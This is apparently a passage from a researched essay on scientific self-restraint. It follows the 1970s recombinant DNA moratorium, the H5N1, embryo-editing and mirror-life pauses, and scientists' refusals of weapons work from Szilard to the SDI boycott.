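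Soon after the UCSF story appeared, an environmental group discovered that the NIH had no formal agreement on file for Charles Thomas's experiments at Harvard Medical School. Thomas had helped to write the guidelines and openly called the dangers imaginary. Investigators found that he had followed the rules, and that he, Harvard and the NIH shared the blame for muddled paperwork. His recombinant DNA grants were still on hold for five months, so the investigation was itself a punishment for a laboratory that depended on the NIH.

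Martin Cline's breach was deliberate. Cline, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wanted to treat inherited blood diseases by inserting working genes into patients' cells. He applied to UCLA's committee on human experiments in May 1979. In July 1980, before the committee had decided, he treated one patient in Israel and another in Italy. The committee rejected his proposal later that month because it wanted more experiments on mice first. Cline had told the Israeli reviewers that he would not use recombinant DNA, then used it because he thought it more likely to work. According to Cook-Deegan, he had given both patients the same false assurance.

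Rumours spread among blood specialists. An NIH ethicist telephoned Cline, who denied having done the experiments, but the *Los Angeles Times* published the story in October. The Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* (1980) reported that UCLA had asked him to step down temporarily as a division chief while it investigated. He later resigned the post. The NIH required him to get its approval before starting new research on human subjects or with recombinant DNA, and sent its findings to the reviewers of his future grant applications. It also withheld $162,283 for a project on mice. Cline appealed, arguing that UCLA's review had been slow and inexpert. The Departmental Appeals Board, in *UCLA School of Medicine* (1982), accepted that the process might have been faulty but ruled that this did not excuse him. One member of the NIH council that had recommended the cut thought it too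 harsh.

Cline's more serious offence was breaking the rules on human subjects, so the severity of his punishment is only weak evidence about the recombinant DNA guidelines. Cook-Deegan judged that the greatest harm was to Cline's reputation, since most molecular biologists still knew his name, and why, more than fifteen years later. No committee had to impose that penalty, although the official findings presumably made it last.

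The problems in these cases came to light through journalists, rivals, campaigners and gossip, not inspectors. The NIH office in charge of the guidelines admitted that it was "desperately understaffed". This kind of detection works best for results that scientists want to publish, because a researcher who claims to be the first to clone a mammalian gene, for example, has to explain how it was done.

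The moratorium required scientists to hold off on a narrow set of experiments for seven months, whereas the guidelines covered years of work, including races for some of the greatest prizes in biology. The breaches of the guidelines therefore don't show that a voluntary norm works better than one backed by money. Cook-Deegan suspected that scientists would have broken the guidelines more often if the rules had been more burdensome or less responsive to evidence.

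### Why scientists complied

The field was small in 1974. Michael Imperiale, a biologist at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Public that a "very tiny number of people" did this kind of work, which made it possible to keep it under some control. The astronomer Martin Rees has argued that a voluntary consensus would be much harder to reach in today's larger and more commercial field.

The leaders of the moratorium were also eminent. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a social history of the controversy, compared the list of signers to a *Who's Who* of molecular biology. The signers included James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, and several future Nobel laureates. Cohen and Boyer signed too, although their own technique had prompted the alarm. A young researcher who broke the moratorium would have offended people who could influence grants, jobs and publications. Berg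 thought the public trusted the scientists because those with the most to gain from the research had pointed out its risks.

The political climate helped. Many American scientists had protested the Vietnam War, and the history of the atomic bomb was a familiar warning. Mertz, who had recently been a student activist, was upset at losing her thesis project, but said she did not want to create a monster that killed a million people, however small the chance.

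Legal liability and NIH money came into play later. The moratorium had already held for seven months when Dworkin spoke on liability, so his talk can explain why scientists were ready to accept rules, but not why they had held back until then. The NIH made compliance a condition of funding only after Asilomar. The moratorium itself therefore held mainly because of peer pressure, genuine concern and the expectation that the wait would be short.

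Fear of legislation strongly motivated scientists to agree on rules. Brenner repeatedly warned at Asilomar that the government would step in if the scientists did nothing. The threat was real, since members of Congress introduced 16 bills within a few years and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some research at Harvard and MIT for several months. No federal law passed. Self-regulation may deserve some credit, but Berg thought the decisive event was the founding of Genentech, an early biotechnology company, and its sale of shares to investors. Once the technique promised to make money, he said, politicians lost interest in banning it. Cook-Deegan also pointed to growing evidence of safety and vigorous lobbying by scientists.

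Berg and Baltimore attributed the agreement at Asilomar to a narrow technical agenda. The participants discussed whether particular organisms might escape and cause disease, and left out questions of ethics and politics. Berg contrasted this with later meetings on embryonic stem cells, where people who disagreed about when life begins could not reach consensus on anything. These are the recollections of organisers with reputations to protect, but the contrast is plausible because experiments can settle a dispute about whether a bacterium survives in a sewer.

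### Why companies followed rules that did not bind them

The guidelines did not apply to companies without NIH funding, and many expected industry to ignore them. Baltimore told Grace that everyone in industry obeyed every recommendation of the RAC, and Berg thought companies complied better than almost any university. Neither cited an independent check, so Baltimore may have overstated compliance, but no prominent counterexample has emerged.

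Berg's explanation was that companies had to worry about their neighbours, who had heard that the experiments might cause cancer. If the neighbours had learned that a company was ignoring the safety rules, they could have picketed its laboratories and factories and forced them to close. A secure building cost less than a closure, and companies could afford one more easily than universities could. Baltimore also mentioned fear of bad publicity and respect for the expertise behind the rules. Liability probably mattered as well, since a company that had ignored the accepted standard would have been in a weak legal position if someone fell ill.

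Timing made compliance easier. According to Berg, most corporate laboratories had nobody who understood the technique for the first five or ten years, and his department ran a programme to teach their scientists. Companies therefore entered a field that already had rules, though incomplete ones. *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (*Science*, 1983), an account of the first commercial health product made this way, notes that work on the product began before there were federal guidelines for large-scale production, and the developers had to take their own steps to win acceptance for it.

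### Criticisms and replies

The feared hazard proved to be close to nonexistent. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had performed hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. The precautions were therefore never really tested, and there is some reason to doubt they would have worked. George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, later found that bacteria with the sort of disability used for containment could survive by feeding on the contents of burst wild *E. coli*. Grace adds that even a precaution that works may achieve little against an extreme hazard. If dangerous organisms escape once a month, halving the rate would make a mild stomach bug half as common, but if the first escape would destroy civilisation, it would delay that by only about a month.

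Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon decided that it was a mistake and complained of losing a couple of years. Berg conceded that the committee had overestimated the risk but replied that it had no data and chose the prudent course. He said most members believed the experiments carried little or no risk, but none could put the probability at zero. That is a fair defence, because a precaution against an unlikely disaster can be sensible even if the disaster never comes. The harmless outcome still limits what the case can show, because the rules could be relaxed as the danger faded, and biologists never had to give up valuable research permanently.

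Critics also object that the organisers excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans. Krimsky argued that a meeting about the hazards of experiments scientists wanted to do could supply only part of a policy. Berg answered that the participants had no control over germ warfare and that the medical uses were still remote, while Baltimore said that scientists were unqualified to settle moral questions for everyone else. One working group nevertheless called for a treaty banning the construction of genetically altered microbes for military use. The Soviet Union later used recombinant DNA in its weapons programme. Cline attempted human gene therapy only five years after the conference, sooner than the organisers had expected.

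Krimsky's most serious charge was that interested parties had made the decision. Most participants came from fields that stood to benefit from the research, few came from the health sciences, and none represented environmental interests. He thought the organisers had feared losing control of the issue if they invited a wider group. Berg replied that journalists had joined in the discussions and kept the meeting from looking secretive. The NIH also added people from outside science to the RAC after the committee began work. Neither point fully answers Krimsky, because the journalists could report the recommendations but had no say in drafting them, and the new members joined after the scientists had set the framework. However, researchers probably would not have complied as readily with rules written by outsiders.

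The dissenters complained of pressure. Cohen said people who disagreed were afraid to say so, and compared the proceedings to a witch hunt. Boyer called the week a nightmare. Cohen, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against the organisers' statement. The organisers edited it after the vote, and another participant, Robert Sinsheimer, complained that the final version differed in several significant respects. The organisers also declined to publish one working group's full report, fearing it would look like a minority opinion. The size of the majority suggests that most participants did support the main recommendations, particularly as the organisers had expected to lose. But a show of hands in front of the field's most powerful figures is poor evidence of private belief. The pressure Cohen resented probably also helped maintain the moratorium, since its leaders had no other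 means of enforcement.

### Reassessments after fifty years

*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) presented the guidelines as proof that scientists can regulate themselves, but observed that nobody had since matched the Asilomar participants' openness to other disciplines, the press and the public. Commentators at the fiftieth anniversary in 2025 were more reserved. Luis Campos, a historian of science who helped organise a commemorative meeting at Asilomar, called the original conference "legendary" and noted that people invoke it in many different ways.

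Several of them paid more attention to commerce. In *Money and murder*, an essay on what he called the "dark side" of the meeting, Cobb (2025) pointed out that companies had sent representatives in 1975. Yi (2025) traced how, by the late 1970s, worries about biosafety had increasingly given way to complaints about the effects of regulation and university patents on scientific competition and laboratory culture. The insulin race at UCSF involved both kinds of concern.

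About 300 people attended the anniversary meeting, and the organisers deliberately invited young scientists from around the world. Imperiale doubted that anyone could repeat the original meeting, because the tools are now cheap and widespread, and he had come to believe that researchers should not decide such questions alone. Some technical assumptions from 1975 also no longer hold. The NIH guidelines relied on keeping organisms inside a laboratory or ensuring they died outside it, but John Marken of the California Institute of Technology described plans for engineered microbes that would live in the open, such as bacteria that detect and repair cracks in concrete.

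## Case histories: later moratoriums in biology

The biologists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 worked in a small field that depended heavily on one funder and had almost no commercial rivals. Since then, biologists have tried to hold back three other kinds of work: making bird flu more transmissible, making babies from edited embryos, and building organisms from mirror-image molecules. Only the norm against making babies from edited embryos is known to have been broken, but it was also the hardest of the three to keep.

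### H5N1 influenza

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Two teams then made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which often stand in for humans in influenza research. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo. A laboratory accident could have released such a virus, and publishing the methods could have helped someone make it deliberately. A US advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the two studies without key details. The panel had no legal power over the journals, as Epstein (2025) explains in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

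On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause. They would not do any work that led to H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals, or any experiments with live viruses already known to spread between ferrets. Fouchier admitted that the organisers were worried that the government might step in and stop the research, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012). "It's a pity that it has come to this," he said. Anthony Fauci, whose institute at the NIH had sponsored both studies, said researchers had been wary of an open-ended halt.

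Nobody has reported a breach of the pause. The people best placed to break it had signed it. The NIH and other US agencies also promised to abide by it, so a laboratory that continued the work with their money would have had to defy its funder.

In February the World Health Organization convened a meeting that recommended continuing the pause until the authorities had settled the safety conditions for further work, and the researchers agreed. By October three of the leading signers, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, wanted to resume. Their paper, *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended*, argued that some countries had now met the conditions and that it was unreasonable to wait for all of them. But the authorities they cited disagreed about what was safe. A Dutch commission thought the enhanced level 3 laboratory in Rotterdam was still adequate, while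 Canada's public health agency required level 4, the highest, for any H5N1 virus that could spread efficiently between people. The signers declared the pause over in January 2013, a year after it began.

The NIH had used the pause to draft rules for funding this research. It discussed them with influenza researchers in December 2012, and its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), issued them on 21 February 2013, about a month after the pause ended. Any proposed experiment likely to make H5N1 transmissible among mammals through the air needed approval from HHS as well as the funding agency. It also had to meet seven criteria, including that such a virus could evolve naturally and that no safer method could answer the same question.

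Before the funder acted, the volunteers had delayed a narrow set of experiments for a year. That was useful, and much longer than the 60 days they had first offered. But they never promised to withhold the two studies that had caused the alarm. The advisory panel reversed its position in March 2012, voting unanimously to publish a revised version of one paper and 12 to 6 to publish the other, and both appeared during the pause. The volunteers also decided for themselves when the conditions for resuming had been met.

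Two years later, the field was too divided to agree to another voluntary moratorium. In 2014, US government laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax bacteria by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a milder flu strain with H5N1. These accidents made it harder to trust any laboratory with an enhanced virus, though none of them had involved one. A group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had properly assessed the risks. Fouchier and Kawaoka joined a rival group, Scientists for Science, which replied that such research was essential and could be done safely.

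The government paused funding on 17 October 2014 for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. An agency head could grant an exception only for work "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". HHS lifted the pause on its own funding in December 2017, when it adopted a new review process. The funding pause lasted more than three times as long as the researchers' voluntary one, covered more viruses, and did not need their consent.

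The pause and the rules that followed covered only work paid for by the US government, and someone had to recognise that a project fell within them. A funder can punish a breach severely, but only after it has classified the work as covered. Epstein reports that HHS reviewed only four proposals in the seven years after 2017. It approved two with changes, funded only the less dangerous parts of another, and rejected one. Yet in a separate survey, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. Several may have worked at the same institution, and some may have misunderstood the definition. If they understood it correctly, most of the research was not being reviewed.

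### Editing human embryos

CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, made it far easier for researchers to alter genes. A change made in an early embryo can enter every cell of the resulting child, including the eggs or sperm, and so pass to later generations. The tool may also cut in the wrong place or alter only some of the cells. These hazards threaten particular children and their descendants, whereas a pandemic virus threatens whole populations. Embryo editing is still a good test of whether scientists can enforce a norm that many people are able to break.

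In December 2015, the national science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. David Baltimore, who had signed the recombinant DNA letter in 1974, chaired the organising committee. The committee's statement said it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with any clinical use of germline editing until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. The organisers did not call this a moratorium, and they gave nobody the job of deciding when the conditions had been met. In 2017 a report from the US National Academies made the position less clear by concluding that clinical trials might be permissible under strict criteria.

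By then a competent molecular biologist working with a fertility clinic could attempt an edited pregnancy, and He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, did. In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, journalists discovered his trial and he announced the birth of twin girls. He had edited their embryos to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, although there were already safer ways to protect the children from infection. A third child was born the following year.

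Several eminent scientists had known of He Jiankui's plans. Stephen Quake, his former supervisor at Stanford, heard about them in 2016 and later learned of the pregnancy. Two other Stanford academics, Matthew Porteus and William Hurlbut, discussed the work with him and tried to dissuade him. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of his companies, learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018. Mello objected and asked not to hear any more, but stayed on as an adviser for several months. None of them spoke out publicly. Stanford investigated its own staff and cleared them of misconduct.

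Baltimore told the Hong Kong summit that there had been "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community" because of a lack of transparency. More specifically, the people best placed to detect a breach did so months before the birth, but they had no agreed place to report it and no clear duty to do so. They could also tell themselves that a Chinese ethics committee had approved the project. Private disapproval from famous colleagues, which had been so influential in the 1970s, did not stop a scientist who expected to be celebrated for going first. This was close to a textbook case of the unilateralist's curse, because so many people were able to act.

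The serious penalties for He Jiankui's embryo editing came from his employer and the state. His university dismissed him in January 2019. That December, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. It gave two collaborators lighter sentences. The court found that the three had no licence to practise medicine and had forged ethical review documents. It therefore punished a breach of a scientific norm with a law meant to protect patients from unqualified doctors. China later made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo.

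In March 2019, Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and 16 other scientists and ethicists, including Paul Berg, published a call in *Nature* for a global moratorium on clinical use. They wanted governments to commit to a fixed period, perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself. Although the organisers of the Hong Kong summit had condemned the Chinese experiment, they had also said it was time to define a responsible path towards clinical trials, and Baltimore disliked the word "moratorium". No global agreement followed. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced in 2019 that he hoped to implant edited embryos, Russia's health ministry called this premature. He is not known to have gone ahead.

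In May 2025, two learned societies for gene and cell therapy and an industry association proposed a ten-year moratorium. They had no authority over the start-ups then entering the field. One, Preventive, announced later that year that it had raised $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that another, Origin Genomics in New York, is trying to prove that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

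The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) describes work with base editing, a newer method that often performs better than earlier forms of CRISPR and may make it possible to engineer embryos. The objection that gene editing is too crude will therefore weaken, and people who relied on it will have to decide whether they object to the practice itself.

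Scientists have mostly complied so far, and no other team is known to have produced a child from an edited embryo. It is hard to give the norm much of the credit, because many countries ban the practice and since 2015 Congress has prevented the US drug regulator from considering applications for it. Before base editing, few doctors would have wanted to take the medical risk anyway.

### Mirror life

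Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. Known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules and might fail to detect it, while the viruses and amoebae that limit ordinary bacteria probably could not feed on it. If it escaped, nobody could retrieve it, and it might cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants.

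Biologists were enthusiastic about mirror bacteria only a few years before they turned against the idea. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a four-day workshop in 2019 at which about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists chose mirror bacteria as an exciting project for the US National Science Foundation to support. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute recalled that everybody thought it was "cool" and that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room. The foundation awarded $4 million, and public funders in China and Europe supported related work.

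The doubts began outside this group. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, paid Kevin Esvelt of MIT to investigate biosecurity threats, including mirror life. In February 2022, Esvelt took his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman couldn't, and neither could the ecologists and immunologists he consulted. They then brought in people who had been trying to build mirror cells, such as Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, and asked them to refute the argument. Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant, came to accept it.

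In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, published a warning in *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that the danger was not extraordinary. They also asked funders not to support work aimed at creating them. Before publication, they briefed the White House, the United Nations, and officials in Britain and Singapore, and they reached the Chinese government indirectly.

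Two of the signers later wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar statement after the anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other American funders have since ruled out paying for such work. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but the major scientific bodies had not declared one by February 2026. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity specialist in Britain, was disappointed, because he thought a ban on research aimed directly at creating mirror life was a simple request.

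Governments have moved slowly since then. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026), a newsletter from biosecurity groups, lists a British commitment to work on reducing the risk and a joint statement by an American and a Chinese arms control organisation that nobody should ever create mirror organisms. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has convened a working group to recommend policies. In November 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), from the research organisation RAND, reported that mirror life did not yet exist and might be 10 to 30 years away.

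That distance made it easy to stop, because no laboratory had a mirror bacterium to give up or a rival about to finish one. There was little money to lose either. The Venter Institute's statement *Risks of mirror bacteria* found no beneficial use for the organisms and recommended that research on individual mirror molecules continue. These molecules may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down more slowly, and chemists can already make them without a living mirror cell. Adamala and a few others gave up a long-term ambition, but most signers kept all the work that was likely to earn them papers, patents or grants in the next decade. In the threshold game, this would be like reducing what a player loses by stopping from 2 to nearly 0.

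Scientists agree less about limits that would rule out useful research. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, could manufacture mirror drugs more efficiently, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to creating a mirror organism. Adamala would draw the line at mirror ribosomes, while Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China thinks they are worth developing and are still far from a living cell. Others doubt that mirror organisms are a serious hazard. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas told Ornes that they were about number 382 on his list of threats to humanity, and some scientists point out that the immune system already recognises certain sugars in both normal and mirror forms.

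Opinion is also less settled among the people who might have to enforce a ban. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* reports a poll at a meeting of 125 people, many of whom worked in university biosafety or federal oversight. Asked whether to prohibit research explicitly aimed at creating mirror organisms at this stage, 27% said yes, 31% said no and 42% were unsure. Nobody thought that creating mirror life would be free of risk. Some of those opposed may only have thought a ban was premature, but the result is a reason not to treat the signatures of prominent scientists as the view of a whole profession.

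### What changed between the cases

| | H5N1 pause | Embryo editing | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups able to do the work | Few, and the leading ones signed | Many laboratories and clinics | None yet |
| Commercial interest | Little | Slight in 2015, growing since 2025 | Little in organisms, some in mirror molecules |
| Detection | No routine inspection | Colleagues knew months before the public | No routine inspection, but funders see proposals |
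| Who could punish | Mainly the NIH, by withholding money | Employers, courts and medical regulators | Funders, by refusing grants |

In the influenza and embryo cases, the number of groups able to do the work mattered most. A few dozen flu researchers could speak for nearly everyone who might have broken their pause. Many more scientists had access to CRISPR than participants in the 2015 summit could speak for, and one of those scientists broke the norm. The mirror-life agreement has not been tested in this way because no one can yet build the organism.

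Private investment also weakens the sanction that biologists have relied on most, the withholding of research funding. The NIH could hold back influenza research because it funded so much of that work. It can't do the same to embryo editing, since Congress bars federal funding for research that harms or destroys embryos, and the new companies raise money from private investors. A government can still prosecute these companies or refuse to license their treatments, but the companies can look for a country with weaker laws.

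Refusing grants should work better against mirror life while building a mirror organism takes many years of expensive research. But in March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that continued progress could make it cheaper and simpler, as Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*. If that happens, more people will be able to attempt it without funding from those who have promised to refuse it.

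## Case histories: scientists who refused weapons work

The biologists who held back dangerous research usually had their main funder on their side. In weapons research, the funder is normally a government that wants the weapon, sometimes during a war. Long before staff at AI companies objected to military contracts, scientists tried to withhold their results, labour or approval from weapons programmes. Their success depended largely on whether the government needed something only they could supply.

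### Szilard and the secret of fission

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany for England, began to think about nuclear chain reactions in 1933. If a neutron could make an atom release two more neutrons, each of those could set off another atom, and the energy released would multiply. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable, suspected Szilard of wanting to profit from the patent, and found secrecy alien to science. Their doubts about the reaction were reasonable, because nobody then knew of a nuclear process that could sustain it, as the historian Alex Wellerstein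 told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*.

In January 1939, Szilard, by then in New York, learned of fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus when a neutron hits it. Whether this could start a chain reaction depended on how many neutrons each fission released. Only two groups were doing the experiments needed to find out, one at Columbia University, where Szilard and Enrico Fermi worked, and one in Paris under Frédéric Joliot.

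A pact between two groups should have been easy to arrange, but Szilard handled it badly. Fermi's first response to the idea of secrecy was "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that he might later cable to ask him not to publish. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot about fission without mentioning secrecy. The French heard nothing more for weeks, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

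The Columbia group had found the same thing. After a long argument, Fermi agreed to respect the majority's wishes and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. On 31 March, Szilard and his friends sent Paris a detailed plan. Physicists would still submit papers to journals, which would record the date of each discovery but delay printing it. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Physicists would have much less to lose by delaying publication, because they would still get credit for their discoveries. Two prominent British physicists, a rival group in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review* all supported the plan.

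Joliot refused. His group believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact. As far as they knew, the proposal came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia, and Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or another leading figure. They feared that they would struggle to fund nuclear power research if rivals published first, and they expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany anyway. An American news service had also wrongly credited the Washington group with the French group's discovery, so the secret seemed to be out already. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. It prompted official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

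Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission once the war began, but those in the neutral United States kept publishing. Szilard asked a government committee on uranium to organise secrecy, and suggested extra pay for young physicists whose careers would suffer. At a committee meeting in April 1940, an admiral replied that the scientists could censor themselves.

Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin found a way to do that. He had just joined a division of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, and became chairman of its subcommittee on uranium publications. Around June he began asking journal editors to send him all papers on fission before printing them. His committee would clear the harmless ones, circulate the rest to a few researchers, and eventually publish those too, with their original dates and an acknowledgement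 of the authors' public spirit. The editors agreed, and within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission. The physicists ran the system without government involvement. They had a much stronger motive than in 1939, since German troops were overrunning France.

| Finding | Who made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fission releases neutrons | Paris and Columbia groups | Published in March 1939 by the Paris group |
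| Carbon absorbs very few neutrons | Anderson and Fermi, Columbia, spring 1940 | Withheld |
| A reactor could make a new element suitable for a bomb (plutonium) | Turner, Princeton, May 1940 | Withheld |
| Uranium can turn into neptunium, the first step towards plutonium | McMillan and Abelson, Berkeley | Published on 15 June 1940 |

McMillan and Abelson did not realise that their work had anything to do with fission, so a rule that relied on authors to recognise dangerous results would have missed theirs.

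The result for carbon was probably the most valuable secret. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing them, and carbon was the cheapest candidate. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the measurement, but the head of the Columbia group, George Pegram, persuaded him. German scientists then made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never got enough of. The secrecy worked only because the Germans made a mistake when they did the experiment themselves.

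Grace also wrote a case study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation but may not have made much difference, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Szilard wanted to keep the work from the Nazis, but he never asked physicists to stop it, and he went on to help build the first reactor for the American bomb programme.

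### Rotblat and the Franck Report

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would build one first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team in 1944, said this was his reason. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled a dinner that March at which General Leslie Groves, the project's director, said that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year, Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

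When Rotblat decided to leave Los Alamos, the intelligence chief there produced a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. The chief conceded that the dossier was worthless, but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat's official reason was worry about his wife in Poland. Because his colleagues did not know his real reason, they could not follow his example. The project could easily do without one member of a large staff, and it tested a bomb less than seven months after he left.

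Rotblat wrote his account forty years afterwards, and it may be too simple. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013), published in *Science and Engineering Ethics*, calls him the only scientist to walk out but finds that his papers contradict parts of his story. His biographer, Brown (2025), writes in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* that the circumstances were "far more complicated" than Rotblat's version, though "no less noble".

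Rotblat wondered why others who had feared a German bomb did not leave too. From conversations at the time and later, he concluded that the most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared that leaving would harm their careers. He believed that these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. This is one man's impression, and a harsh one, but it suggests that agreement about the danger would not have been enough to make the scientists leave.

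Some of the scientists who stayed tried to influence how the government used the bomb. On 11 June 1945, seven of them, working under the physicist James Franck at the project's Chicago laboratory, sent the Secretary of War *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), which proposed demonstrating the bomb to United Nations representatives in a desert or on a barren island. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan could destroy the trust needed for international control, and that without an agreement an arms race would begin by the morning after the first demonstration. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome America's head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, in 1949.

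The report had little chance of changing the decision because a government committee had already recommended using the bomb without warning. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) recounts that Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide falsely told him that the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, was out of town. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, added a note complaining that the scientists had ignored the lives the bomb might save. A panel of senior scientists then advised that there was "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Szilard organised a petition that attracted 69 signatures in Chicago and 67 at Oak Ridge, where the project enriched uranium, but neither Stimson nor President Truman saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

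Franck and his colleagues offered advice and did not threaten to stop work. By then a strike would have achieved little, because the first test was only five weeks away. Physicists had been hardest to replace a year or two earlier, when the design was still uncertain, but most of them feared a German bomb then.

### The Göttingen Eighteen

On 12 April 1957, eighteen leading West German nuclear scientists declared that none of them would help to produce, test or use nuclear weapons. They included Otto Hahn, who had helped to discover fission, and Werner Heisenberg, who had worked on Germany's wartime nuclear project. The United States already kept nuclear weapons in West Germany, and Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's government wanted battlefield nuclear weapons for its own new army. According to the University of Göttingen's *The “Göttingen Manifesto”*, the scientists had first tried to stop this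 plan in private discussions.

In the English text published by the University of Göttingen, the signers accept that fear of the hydrogen bomb helps to keep the peace, but do not trust it to do so for long. They argue that a small country like West Germany would protect itself best by voluntarily giving up all nuclear weapons. The Spectator's *Adenauer and the Gottingen Veto* (1957) read the statement as a hint that the signers would not cooperate with any attempt to build a German bomb.

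West Germany never built a nuclear weapon, but it had already promised its allies in 1954 not to make them on its territory. Adenauer planned to equip the army to fire American warheads, which would stay in American custody. Parliament approved this in March 1958, less than a year after eighteen scientists signed the Göttingen declaration. They were among the country's most accomplished nuclear scientists, but the plan did not require their skills because American scientists had already developed the warheads.

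The refusal could still have mattered if a later government had wanted an independent bomb, because it would have had to start without the country's best-known physicists and against their public opposition. But alliance politics better explains why West Germany never built one. The country depended on the United States for protection, its neighbours feared a German bomb, and in 1969 it signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

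The signers also gave up little by refusing. Nobody had asked them to build a bomb, and they remained free to work on civilian nuclear power. In a dissertation on the declaration, Lorenz describes the signers as acting together for different motives and treats their statement partly as public relations for nuclear physics. Mixed motives make it harder to know how many would have kept the pledge under real pressure from the government, but they do not make the pledge insincere.

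### The boycott of the Strategic Defense Initiative

In 1983, President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shield the United States from nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. Critics, who called it "Star Wars", thought the shield would not work and that trying to build it would provoke the Soviet Union into building more missiles. In the spring of 1985, researchers at Cornell and the University of Illinois began collecting signatures for a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". In the text, which the American Physical Society (APS) has reproduced, the signers wrote that they hoped to persuade Congress not to support the programme, and that prestigious universities would lend it legitimacy by taking part.

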